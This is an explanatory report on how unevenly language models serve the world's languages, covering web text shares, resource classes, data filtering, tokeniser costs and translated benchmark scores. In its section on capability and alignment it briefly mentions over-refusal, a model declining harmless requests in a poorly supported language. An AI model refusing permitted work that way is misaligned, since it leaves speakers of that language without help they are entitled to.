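# Unequal languages in AI: which tongues models serve well, which are made safe, and who decides

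## Basic facts about languages, states and language models

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do many translation and tutoring tools. The models work better in some languages than in others, and developers have also put more effort into making them safe in some languages. Much of the difference comes from how much text people have put online in each language. The rest comes from decisions by the companies and researchers who build and test models, and by governments, which have long ranked their citizens' languages and now pay for AI in a few of them.

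### Languages, speakers and text

Ethnologue, a widely used catalogue of the world's languages, lists over 7,000 living ones, according to Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026). The count includes languages that nobody speaks as a first language any more, as long as a community still identifies with them. A few languages have very large numbers of speakers, led by English, Mandarin Chinese and Hindi. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), which sorted the catalogue by population and by how secure each language is, found many that are endangered and have few speakers.

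Digital text is more lopsided still. The most convenient public measure comes from Common Crawl, a project that repeatedly copies a large part of the open web and lets anyone download the result. Many developers start from its copies. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, a test of how well models command 30 languages, set speakers against pages in a crawl from early 2026. Seven of the languages give an idea of the range:

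| Language | Speakers, first and second language (millions) | Share of crawled pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 |

Per speaker, Icelandic has some 800 times as many web pages as Tagalog. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to the Philippine internet running largely in English. The shares are rough because language-detection software probably misses some text in non-Latin scripts, but no plausible correction would close gaps this large. English accounted for about 49.6% of websites in July 2026, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026), which is higher than its share of pages. English speakers are about 18.5% of the world's speakers, according to an estimate in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts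 the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026).

### What "low-resource" means

Researchers call a language high-resource if it has a lot of digital text, recorded speech and labelled data for training models, and low-resource if it has little, regardless of how many people speak it. Labelled data is material that people have marked up for a task, such as recordings with transcripts or questions with correct answers.

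About 55 million people speak Bhojpuri, mainly in India and Nepal. Yet *A Breadth-First Catalog of Text Processing, Speech Processing and Multimodal Research* (2025), a survey of work on South Asian languages, found four papers on Bhojpuri: one on recognising names in text, one on translating Hindi synonym sets, one on speech recordings and one on tagging parts of speech. *Recognizing Every Voice* (2025) reported that the big Indian speech collections also hold very little Bhojpuri.

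A language can also be rich in one resource and poor in another. Persian accounts for about 0.7% of crawled pages, slightly more than Arabic, but *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* argues that it lacks labelled data. Bengali has over 270 million speakers, yet *A Unified Denoising and Adaptation Framework for Self-Supervised Bengali Dialectal ASR* (2025) counts it as low-resource because developers of speech recognition have so little annotated material. Bengali text is also scarce on the web, appearing on fewer than one website in a thousand according to W3Techs' *Usage of Bengali as content language broken down by web panels* (2026).

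Researchers use the term "low-resource" loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) found that some papers apply it to languages with few speakers, and others to languages with millions, such as Quechua. Others use it for the languages of communities without computers or phones, where the elders who know the language best may be the least able to record it online.

### The six classes of Joshi and colleagues, and what has changed

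The usual starting point for ranking languages by resources is older than today's chatbots. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, sorted about 2,500 languages on two counts. For labelled data they counted the datasets in two large catalogues, and for unlabelled text they counted Wikipedia pages. Six groups came out, to which they gave rather colourful names:

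| Class | Resources | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the Left-Behinds | Almost nothing of either kind | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1, the Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Cherokee, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2, the Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3, the Rising Stars | Much text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
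| 4, the Underdogs | Very much text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Dutch, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5, the Winners | Plenty of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Bhojpuri is in the same class as Cherokee and Navajo, while Dutch, with about half as many speakers as Bhojpuri, is three classes higher. Joshi and colleagues compared Dutch with Somali. They put Dutch at 29 million native speakers and Somali at 18 million, but Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles to Somali's 5,500, and 69 catalogued datasets to Somali's 2.

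Both measures have weaknesses. Each dataset counts equally, whatever its size, on the reasoning that each represents a certain amount of effort. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) points out that Wikipedia is often a poor guide to how much text exists, and proposes using Common Crawl data instead. Afrikaans was the only African language to reach class 3.

The amount of usable text has also grown since 2020, so Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues replaced the six classes with four tiers in *BYOL* (2026), a Microsoft project for adding languages to existing models. They counted the words for each language in a cleaned collection of web text covering over 1,000 languages, described in *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025). Languages with at most 5 million words, roughly fifty long novels, are in the extreme-low tier, and they consider it infeasible to train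 a model directly in these languages. The low tier extends to 2 billion words and the middle tier to 100 billion, and high-resource languages have more than that. They estimate that fewer than 100 languages have enough text to make a real difference to a modern model.

*DCAD-2000* (2025) gathered text in 2,282 languages but counted only 155 as high- or medium-resource. Some individual placements are also out of date. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warned that the 2020 classes may understate what is available now, and noted that recent papers still describe Basque, in class 4, as a low-resource language. The overall skew has held up better. Mbengue (2026), in *In Data or Invisible*, repeated the exercise with Wikipedia and three large public databases of facts and found the same pattern, with most written languages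 absent altogether.

### How developers make a model, and where they choose languages

The work begins with collecting text. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data had always leaned towards English, and asked speakers of other languages to send in website addresses. By September 2025, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025), 67 people had responded and the project had added over 4,700 addresses, a small number for a project that copies billions of pages.

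Developers then sort and clean what they have collected. They first run a classifier, a small program that guesses each document's language from a fixed list. One common classifier covers 176 languages, and the one that Penedo and colleagues chose covers 1,880. Text in a language missing from the list is discarded or labeled as another language. Many Indian speakers mix languages within a single sentence, which linguists call code-mixing, but the classifier still gives each mixed document only one label.

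The developers also set the minimum confidence score the classifier must give a document for it to be kept. For Swahili, Penedo and colleagues got the best models with a low threshold, which still removed almost 65% of the documents the classifier had marked as Swahili. A higher threshold that suits Arabic or Russian would have removed more. Developers then remove near-copies and pages that look like junk. Rules for spotting junk, such as the share of lines that end in punctuation, often need adjusting for each language.

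Before training, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, the units a model processes. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Developers choose the text they use to build the tokeniser, and a tokeniser that suits English may cut a Telugu word into many more tokens than an English one, so the same message takes longer to process and costs more to send in Telugu.

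In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token and adjusts its internal numbers when it is wrong. Recent models train on trillions of tokens. Developers decide how much of this text is in each language. A language with a small share can still benefit from the rest, because some of what a model learns in one language carries over to another, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer.

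Pretraining alone produces a program that continues text. Alignment training turns that program into an assistant. Developers show the model example answers, reward the answers that people or other AI models prefer, and often give it written principles to follow. Safety training is the part of alignment training that aims to prevent harmful answers. It teaches the model to refuse some requests, and refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal.

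Someone has to choose which languages get this work, and the choice does not depend only on how much text each language has. Burkert and colleagues list ten languages that, in their judgement, get dedicated training after pretraining from every major developer. The list includes Korean and Arabic but leaves out Czech and Indonesian, which each have more web pages than either Korean or Arabic.

Zamir and colleagues went through the training stages on a small scale for Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and Māori. They took an existing multilingual model and continued its pretraining on text in the new language, much of it machine-translated from English. Then they trained it on sample instructions and answers, again largely translated. A model is at bottom a long list of numbers, so they could combine the result with the original by arithmetic:

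merged model = base + α × (instruction-trained − base) + β × (language expert − base)

The "base" is the original model after pretraining only. The first bracket adds the ability to follow instructions, the second adds the new language, and α and β set how much of each to add. Across twelve tests, the Chichewa and Māori models scored about 12% better on average than strong multilingual models.

The last stage is testing, where the choice of languages matters because developers tend to fix the faults they can measure. Many tests are translated benchmarks, whose questions were written in one language, usually English, and then translated by a person or a machine. When Penedo and colleagues tried 197 tests in nine languages, they found only 84 informative enough to use. Translated tests can also leave out questions that matter to the people who speak the language. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues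 (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West, so a health test translated from English may not cover what Indian patients want to know. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues welcomed the promise that AI companies made in New Delhi in February 2026 to test models in more languages, though it is not binding.

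Tests that rely on users have their own bias. On Arena, a public website, people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. In a sample of 600 conversations from the site, *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) found that 76.3% were in English, the language of an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian appeared once each.

### What states call a language

An official language is one that the law prescribes or allows for government business, such as courts, forms and parliament. It need not be widely spoken. English is an official language of Malawi, but Zamir and colleagues note that fewer than 4% of the population speak it. A national language is one that a state treats as belonging to the whole country, with or without legal force. Some states have their own categories, such as the 22 "scheduled" languages in India's Constitution.

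A minority language is one whose speakers are outnumbered in a given state, so the label depends on where the borders are. A minority language can still have high status. For example, Tamil is an official language of Sri Lanka and Singapore, though its speakers are a minority in both.

A standard language is a variety with an agreed spelling and grammar, which schools teach and dictionaries record. A dialect is the variety of a region or social group, and it differs from other varieties in pronunciation, vocabulary or grammar. Standard languages usually began as dialects, often those of a capital or a court.

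A variety usually counts as a language rather than a dialect when a state, or a movement that wants one, has given it its own standard, schools and name. In the 1940s, an audience member at a lecture by the Yiddish scholar Max Weinreich said that "a language is a dialect with an army and navy." Whether speakers understand each other is not a reliable test. Danes and Norwegians often can, but Norwegian is no longer called a dialect of Danish. The Chinese government calls Mandarin and Cantonese dialects of Chinese, although their speakers mostly cannot understand each other. Elsewhere, people in each village understand those in the next, but people at the two ends of the chain do not understand each other, so any line between languages is arbitrary.

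Even the total number of languages depends on such decisions. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* started with 7,139 Ethnologue entries and had 6,420 left after merging alternate names, dialects and minor splits. The builders of AI face the same problem. Burkert and colleagues tested only languages with a settled standard and an authority behind it. This ruled out Kurdish, which has two competing standards, two scripts and no single body to decide between them. Kurdish speakers have no state of their own to set up such a body. Burkert and colleagues concede that their judgement is politically sensitive in places and favours languages with institutions behind them.

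### Two questions to keep apart

Capability in a language means how well a model works in it, for example whether it can interpret a question in Bhojpuri, find the answer and express it in good Bhojpuri. Alignment means whether the model behaves as its developers intended when someone writes to it in that language, including whether it refuses the dangerous requests that it would refuse in English and helps with the harmless ones.

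A model's skill in a language and its safety in that language are easy to confuse when only its answers are visible. A model that declines a harmless question in Bhojpuri may be too cautious, or it may have misread the question. A model that gives a useless answer to someone asking in Bhojpuri how to make a poison has done no harm, but only because its Bhojpuri is poor, and that protection will disappear as the model improves. A low rate of harmful answers in a language is therefore no evidence that the model is useful in it, nor does a good exam score show that it is safe.

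## How far models fall short outside English

On translated exams, the strongest models now score almost as well in other widely spoken languages as in English. Cheaper models still lag well behind in languages such as Yoruba. The exams do not measure writing, listening or knowledge of a region's culture.

### Scores on a translated exam

Some of the most detailed recent figures are in Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers on the company's Claude models. They cover Global-MMLU, a version in 42 languages of an English exam called MMLU. The original has four-option questions on 57 subjects, including medicine, law and US history. In late 2026 Anthropic listed results for English and 14 other languages, giving each score as a percentage of the same model's English score. Anthropic had published a similar table for older models in October 2025. Six of the languages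 show the pattern:

| Language | Fable 5.2 (2026 table) | Opus 5.5 (2026) | Haiku 5.5 (2026) | Opus 4 (2025 table) | Haiku 3.5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8% | 99.3% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 94.6% |
| Arabic | 99.6% | 99.3% | 96.6% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 99.2% | 96.6% | 96.7% | 80.1% |
| Bengali | 99.2% | 98.6% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 72.9% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 98.3% | 94.0% | 89.5% | 64.7% |
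| Yoruba | 98.5% | 96.3% | 87.0% | 78.9% | 46.1% |

The choice of model matters far more in some languages than in others. Switching from Fable 5.2 to the cheaper Haiku 5.5 lowers the relative score by 1.7 points in Spanish and by 11.5 in Yoruba. An app maker who picks the cheaper model therefore reduces quality much more for Yoruba speakers than for Spanish speakers.

A relative score of 87% can also sound better than it is. Anthropic does not list the raw scores, but if Haiku 5.5 answered 90% of the questions correctly in English, it would answer about 78% correctly in Yoruba, and its error rate would rise from 10% to 22%. The differences for Fable 5.2 are too small to support firm conclusions. Anthropic left out up to 1.7% of the questions for any one score, because its safety filters blocked them or the model did not answer, and even Fable's shortfall in Yoruba is smaller than that.

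Most of the gap in Yoruba appears to have closed in the year between the two Haiku models, but the two tables are not directly comparable. For the 2025 table, Anthropic used a different translation of MMLU, made by professional translators and documented by OpenAI. Translation errors can make a question harder, easier or impossible to answer, so two translations of the same exam may differ in difficulty. Anthropic also ran the 2026 models at the highest effort setting, which lets them reason at length before answering. The 2025 models also wrote out their reasoning, but Anthropic did not mention a maximum setting. Extra reasoning may help most in languages a model handles poorly, where it has more to work out.

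Random guessing also inflates these relative scores. Guessing on a four-option exam yields about 25%, so a model that scores 80% in English would get a relative score of 31% in Yoruba by guessing alone. After correcting for guessing, Haiku 3.5's 46.1% in Yoruba was therefore closer to zero than to half its English performance.

Some of the progress does show up when the models answer the same questions. In the 2025 table, Sonnet 3.5 scored 64.9% in Yoruba and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 76.7%. The next version, Sonnet 4, scored 76.4% in Yoruba and 87.1% in Swahili, where Sonnet 3.7 had scored 89.2%.

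### Results for other models

For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI and collaborators tested GPT-4o on easy school science questions in English and five African languages. The model answered 94.8% correctly in English, 86.5% in Swahili, 71.4% in Amharic and 65.8% in Yoruba. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 27.3% in Yoruba, about what guessing would give.

By August 2025 the changes from one OpenAI model to the next had become small. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, a translation trade article, compared GPT-5 with OpenAI's earlier o3 model on a professionally translated MMLU. The version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers was marginally better in eight languages, including Yoruba, Swahili and Hindi, and slightly worse in five, including Arabic and Spanish. The version without that reasoning was marginally weaker than o3 in every language tested. OpenAI's *Introducing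 IndQA* (2025), which presented a new Indian test, called such exams saturated, meaning that the top models all score so high that the exams hardly separate them any more.

The gap between models' English and Japanese scores has narrowed quickly. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 50% on MMLU in Japanese, 20 points below its English score. GPT-4o reached about 80%, 9 points below its English score. On a harder version of the exam, GPT-5's Japanese and English scores were within two points of each other.

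Averages over many models look worse. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) groups the scores of 15 models on MMLU-ProX, another translated exam, by region. The mean was 64.6% for 12 languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1% for 12 languages of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3% for five African languages. These averages understate what the best model can do, but many people use weaker ones.

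### How a relative score can rise while a shortfall stays

Suppose that a developer tests an old and a new model in English and Yoruba on two tasks. One is a multiple-choice exam. The other is writing a hundred letters to a landlord, where the score is the number that a native speaker would send without corrections. These figures are invented:

| Task and model | English | Yoruba | Yoruba relative to English | Gap in points |
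|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, old model | 80 | 60 | 75% | 20 |
| Exam, new model | 92 | 88 | 96% | 4 |
| Letters, old model | 60 | 20 | 33% | 40 |
| Letters, new model | 90 | 50 | 56% | 40 |

The developer could truthfully announce that Yoruba had risen from 75% to 96% of the English score on the exam. Yoruba speakers would still find half of the letters unusable, and the gap with English on letters would still be 40 points. The relative score for letters has also risen, from 33% to 56%, because adding 30 points to both languages brings their ratio closer to one without narrowing the gap.

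### What a multiple-choice exam leaves out

Multiple-choice questions don't test how well a model writes. For many African languages, the nearest thing to a writing test is translation into them, one of the tasks in AfroBench. The full benchmark covers 64 African languages and 15 tasks, according to *AfriqueLLM* (2026). *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested several models on a smaller version, with seven tasks in 14 languages. Every model scored higher in English than its average across the African languages. Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. But translating from English or French into African languages was notably harder for the models than the other tasks. According to the report, this is because the other six tasks mainly require a model to understand a language, while translation also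 requires it to produce one.

Google has released much stronger models since Gemini 2.0, so the size of these gaps is out of date. The difference between reading and writing is the more useful finding, though translation only partly tests writing, because a model can translate single sentences acceptably and still write a stiff or odd-sounding page.

IrokoBench, a set of human-translated tests in 17 African languages, covers mathematics, general knowledge and judging whether one sentence follows from another. It documented large gaps in performance between these languages and high-resource ones, as *AfriSyCo* (2026) notes. *AfriSyCo*, which measures how the wording of a follow-up message affects models' answers in six languages, shows how hard it is to make test questions equivalent across languages. Two sets of native speakers per language checked the message templates for meaning, naturalness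 and strength of wording, but the paper does not claim that the messages carry equal force in each language.

Speech is a separate skill, and it matters most to people who speak a language but rarely write it. OpenAI built GPT-4o to process text and audio with the same network, and it answers speech in about a third of a second on average. However, OpenAI's published African-language tests of the model used written questions, so its 86.5% score in Swahili doesn't show how well it handles spoken conversation. Mistakes in recognizing speech also reduce accuracy. If a model gets the words wrong in one spoken question in five and correctly answers 90% of the rest, the speaker gets a right answer only 72% of the time.

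To test local knowledge with IndQA, OpenAI asked 261 Indian experts, including journalists, linguists and artists, to write 2,278 questions in Indian languages on ten areas such as food, law, literature and religion. The experts also listed what a good answer should include or avoid, and gave each point a weight. A second model marks the answers against these points. If three points are worth 5, 3 and 2, an answer that satisfies the first and last gets 7 out of 10.

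OpenAI found that its models had improved significantly over about two years but still had substantial room to improve. To make the test difficult, it tried each question on GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5, and kept only those that most of these models answered badly. The scores therefore do not measure how often a model fails Indian users. As OpenAI acknowledges, this selection may put its own models at a disadvantage against competitors'. The questions also differ between languages, so a lower score in Tamil than in Hindi does not show that the model's Tamil is worse.

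That last limitation also applies to code-mixing. OpenAI included questions in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. A low Hinglish score could come from the mixing or from harder questions. To tell which, a tester would have to ask the same questions in Hindi, English and a natural mixture of both.

*INDIC QA BENCHMARK* tests question answering in 11 major Indian languages. The model gets a passage and answers questions about it, sometimes by copying out the relevant words and sometimes by composing an answer. This mostly tests reading, since the facts are in the passage. Multilingual models did poorly in the low-resource languages, but they did better when the researchers translated the material into English and translated the answer back. Some of the trouble therefore came from working directly in the language rather than from the difficulty of the questions.

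### Languages without a score

Most of the world's more than 7,000 living languages appear in none of these tests. Anthropic's table covers 15 languages (including English), Global-MMLU covers 42 and AfroBench covers 64. IndQA includes ten of India's 22 scheduled languages. It omits the other twelve, including Urdu and Maithili, as well as Bhojpuri, which is not a scheduled language.

Anthropic says Claude can handle most languages written in standard characters from Unicode, the common system for encoding text, and that it has "meaningful capabilities" in those with fewer digital resources. It gives no scores for languages outside the table and advises developers to test the ones they need. A company can do that before it launches an app, but a person who writes to a chatbot in Bhojpuri has no score to consult and may only find out how good the model is by noticing its mistakes.

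The tested languages are also unlikely to be typical of the rest, since testers tend to choose languages that institutions support. Yoruba may be last in Anthropic's table, but it would probably not be near the bottom of a table of all languages.

### Whether weak language support holds back use

Microsoft has repeatedly argued that people might use AI less if models work badly in their language. According to its *AI Diffusion Report*, countries where low-resource languages dominate, such as Malawi and Laos, have lower adoption even after adjusting for income and internet access.

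The company's measure is the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated this share for 147 economies from anonymous data on the use of Microsoft products, adjusting for device ownership and internet access, and found that it rises strongly with a country's wealth. In the second quarter of 2026 the share was 28.8% in the richer Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to *微软报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The gap was 12.6 percentage points, up from 9.8 in the first half of 2025.

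The gap in AI use between the North and the South is, on its own, poor evidence about language. In the first quarter of 2026, AI use was 27.5% in the North and 15.4% in the South. By Microsoft's count, about 90% of people in the North had internet access, compared with 66% in the South. Dividing the number of AI users by the number of people online gives roughly 31% and 23%. Adjusting for internet access therefore removes about two-fifths of the gap, before accounting for income, schooling or language.

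Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, tried to separate language from these other causes. They classified countries by the resources of their dominant language and compared the low-resource group with all other countries. In 2025 the share of people using AI was 9.9% in the low-resource group and 21.3% elsewhere, a gap of 11.4 points. They then adjusted for income per person, electricity, internet access and the age of the population, giving more weight to comparison countries that resembled the low-resource ones. This reduced the gap to 2.1 points, with about 10% of people using AI in the low-resource countries and about 12% predicted for similar countries with better-resourced languages.

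Income and the other measured factors are therefore associated with about four-fifths of the raw gap. The remaining 2.1 points equal about a fifth of actual use in these countries, but this estimate is uncertain. Misra and colleagues estimated the remaining gap in four ways, and in two of them the 95% confidence interval just included zero. The estimate for 2024 was 1.2 points, and its interval also included zero. They found no significant change between the two years. Few countries with well-resourced languages are otherwise similar to those in the low-resource group, and after weighting, the comparison countries provided only as much information as about 21 countries would.

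Some of the country labels are also doubtful. Nigeria and Kenya count as high-resource countries, apparently because of English, although many people there mainly speak other languages. Indonesia is in the low-resource group, even though Misra and colleagues list Indonesian as a mid-resource language. They report that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger effects. A harder problem is that countries whose languages have little text online may also differ in ways their analysis does not include, such as literacy, and those differences could lower AI use however good the language models were.

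Data on a single company's product also suggest that income matters. Anthropic (2025) found that a country with 1% more output per working-age person had about 0.7% more use of Claude per person. If that relation holds at all income levels, a country twice as rich would have about 62% more use. Like Microsoft's figures, this is a correlation, and people in richer countries also tend to speak the languages that models handle best.

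Counting users doesn't show how many people give up their own language to use AI. To look for them, Daepp and Slaughter studied 686,722 conversations that 54,841 regular users had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users in each country so that large countries would not dominate, and used a program to identify the language of each conversation. In most of Europe and the Americas, the share of users who chatted mainly in English was smaller than the share of the population that knows English. In Asia and Africa, it was larger.

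People also tended to use models more in languages where the models did better. Languages in which models averaged below about 65% on MMLU-ProX were rarely used, generally less than a hundredth as much as English, even when they were as widely spoken as Arabic. Above that level, use tended to rise with the score. African languages were almost absent.

People may well have switched to English because the chatbot was better in it, but early users in poorer countries were also probably more educated than their neighbours and more likely to know English. They used the chatbot for schoolwork more than users in rich countries did, and many African schools teach in English or French. A student writing an essay in English would ask in English even if the model were good at Yoruba. Daepp and Slaughter do not claim to have shown a cause, and models have improved a good deal since 2024.

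Microsoft cites better performance in local languages as a key reason for the recent growth of AI use in Asia. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 43% in South Korea, 36% in Thailand and 34% in Japan. Microsoft also notes that ChatGPT use in South Korea surged after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean.

The timing fits, but other countries' figures make the explanation less convincing. In support, Microsoft cites scores on an exam translated into 14 languages, including Japanese and Korean but not Thai. Mongolia, Iran and Laos, whose main languages the exam also leaves out, grew by over 30% too. Indonesia and Bangladesh, whose languages it covers, are not among the 15 fastest-growing countries. Belarus and El Salvador are on that list, though models already worked well in Russian and Spanish. Smartphones, new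 image tools and government programmes may also have contributed.

As a better test, Daepp and Slaughter propose treating the release of an improved model as a natural experiment. Researchers could compare the change in use in countries where the new model is much better in the local language with the change in similar countries where it is not. If language holds people back, use should rise faster in the first group, and more of the new conversations should be in the local language.

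## Where the capability gap comes from

A model can be weak in a language because developers have too little good text in it, because the tokeniser splits its words into many small pieces, or because many languages share one model's limited capacity. Newer tokenisers and larger models have eased the last two problems for many languages. The shortage of text is harder to solve, especially for languages that people rarely write.

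### How much text each language has

In a Common Crawl snapshot from August 2026, 122 language codes each accounted for less than 0.1% of web pages. This count comes from Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, a table that software compiled from Common Crawl's statistics. Gujarati has about 65 million native speakers and 0.0127% of the pages, and Amharic has about 35 million and 0.0046%. The shares for Kashmiri and Cherokee round to zero. The total of 1.7 billion native speakers is a rough guess, because Keenable lists speaker numbers for only seven of the 122 codes.

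The page counts are rough too. Common Crawl's published shares count only each page's main language, and its detector can identify just 160 languages, so the shares omit or mislabel pages in thousands of others. English's share of websites stayed close to half between August 2025 and August 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026).

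The people who turn crawled pages into training data also affect each language's share. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of about 30 trillion tokens of cleaned web text in almost 200 languages. English makes up 55% of it, Spanish about 2%, Czech 0.4% and Basque 0.01%. English made up 35% of the previous HPLT release, and it makes up 78% of FineWeb2 combined with its English companion, FineWeb, though all three collections draw heavily on Common Crawl. Some of the English in HPLT 3.0 is repeated text. For most languages, Oepen and colleagues removed near-copies across the whole collection, but for English, Russian and Chinese they removed them only within each crawl, to save computing power.

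Some widely spoken languages have little text left after cleaning. In FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues kept 589 billion words of Russian, 11 billion of Hindi, 1.9 billion of Tamil and 0.24 billion of Amharic. Icelandic has 1.7 billion words, nearly as many as Tamil, though it has far fewer speakers.

### How small languages lose text and gain the wrong text

Programs that identify languages do well on clean sentences and much worse on real web pages. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had over 80 volunteers mark the language of lines from web pages in 109 languages, then tested eight programs. Each program was scored out of 100, losing points when it missed text in a language or labeled other text as that language. GlotLID, which was used to identify languages in FineWeb2, scored 96.5 on professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web lines, counting only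 languages it covers. The two tests include different languages, which may explain part of the drop.

Using a large language model did not solve the problem. GPT-5 scored 91.8 on a mix of tests in 76 well-covered languages, close to GlotLID's 93.5, but in a set of African languages it scored 66.6 against GlotLID's 90.6.

The web scores probably overstate how well the programs work. The volunteers mostly saw pages that existing programs had already identified as in their language, so text that every program misses never reached them. At the project's online events, some volunteers had hardly anything to mark.

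Small languages are also hard to pick out accurately because pages in other languages vastly outnumber theirs. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100 million pages are in a small language. If a program finds 950 of them and mislabels one in 10,000 of the other pages as that language, it will return about 10,950 pages, and 91% of them will be in other languages.

Penedo and colleagues found this problem in Gilaki, a language of northern Iran related to Persian. Native speakers checked a sample of 2,000 documents that GlotLID had labelled as Gilaki and found that only 2.1% were. The team then kept only documents that contained a word typical of Gilaki and rare elsewhere, or whose web address indicated the language. This raised the share to 27% and removed only 5% of the genuine Gilaki text. For Moroccan Arabic, the same method raised the share from 1.8% to only 4.1%, so most of the 844 million words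 that FineWeb2 lists as Moroccan Arabic are probably not Moroccan Arabic. Similarly, the Bosnian part of HPLT 3.0 is mostly Serbian.

Quality filters can also let in text in the wrong language. One rule discards documents with fewer than two of a language's most common words. For Dagbani, which has about a million native speakers, Penedo and colleagues took the list of common words from the Dagbani Wikipedia. Contributors often paste in English articles to translate later, so the list contained many English words. The filter let through about two terabytes of text identified as Dagbani, most of it English and German. After the team cleaned the list, the filter removed over 99% of that text.

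Much of the text left for small languages is scripture. FineWeb2 has 1,868 sets of text, one for each combination of language and script, and in 70% of them more than half of the documents come from Bible sites or Wikipedia and its sister projects. One reason is that people have put little else online in these languages. Another is that GlotLID learned many of them mainly from Bible translations, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that it tends to favour religious text when it sorts web pages. It is therefore more likely to miss a news report in the same language.

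### The Wikipedia loop

When a language has few other websites, its Wikipedia can strongly influence the models that learn it. Many small editions are full of machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations.

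This can create a loop. Someone who doesn't know a language fills its Wikipedia with machine translations. Developers collect the articles as clean examples of the language, and the next model learns the mistakes in them. People then use that model to produce more articles.

When Kenneth Wehr, a German enthusiast for Greenland, took charge of the Greenlandic edition around 2021, he began by deleting almost everything in it, MIT Technology Review reported. People who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of it, and one article gave Canada a population of 41. Trond Trosterud, a computational linguist at the University of Tromsø, expects AI models to reproduce the faults of such editions.

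It is unclear how much harm the loop has done. To measure it, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with the bad articles and one without, and ask native speakers to compare their writing. The Dagbani case does show that faults in a small Wikipedia can spread into a much larger collection. But deleting bad articles leaves a language that had little text with even less.

### Why some scripts need more tokens

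Most tokenisers use a method called byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes as tokens. Computers store text as bytes, and in the usual encoding a plain Latin letter takes one byte, while a letter of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes three. The method finds the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often in a sample of text, joins them into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size, often between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens in recent models.

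If the sample is mostly English, common English words soon become single tokens. A script that rarely appears in the sample gets few joined tokens, so its words stay split into single letters or even parts of letters.

Researchers measure this with fertility, the average number of tokens per word:

fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words

*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured fertility for 20 African languages. With OpenAI's GPT-5 tokeniser, fertility was 1.22 for English, 1.87 for Swahili, 2.75 for Zulu and 8.97 for Amharic, which has its own script. It reached 10.86 for text in N'Ko, a West African script.

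Fertility, the number of tokens per word, does not by itself determine the cost of a message, because some languages can say the same thing in fewer words. A single Zulu word can express what takes several words in English. Somide divides each language's fertility by that of English and treats the result as the extra cost of saying the same thing, which overstates the cost for languages like Zulu.

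Counting the tokens in whole translated sentences is more accurate. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) did this with 2,009 sentences in Indian languages in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*. The table shows how many tokens each translation needs for every English token. Sarvam is an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam-105B |
|---|---|---|---|
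| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Bhojpuri | 4.69 | 1.77 | 1.57 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

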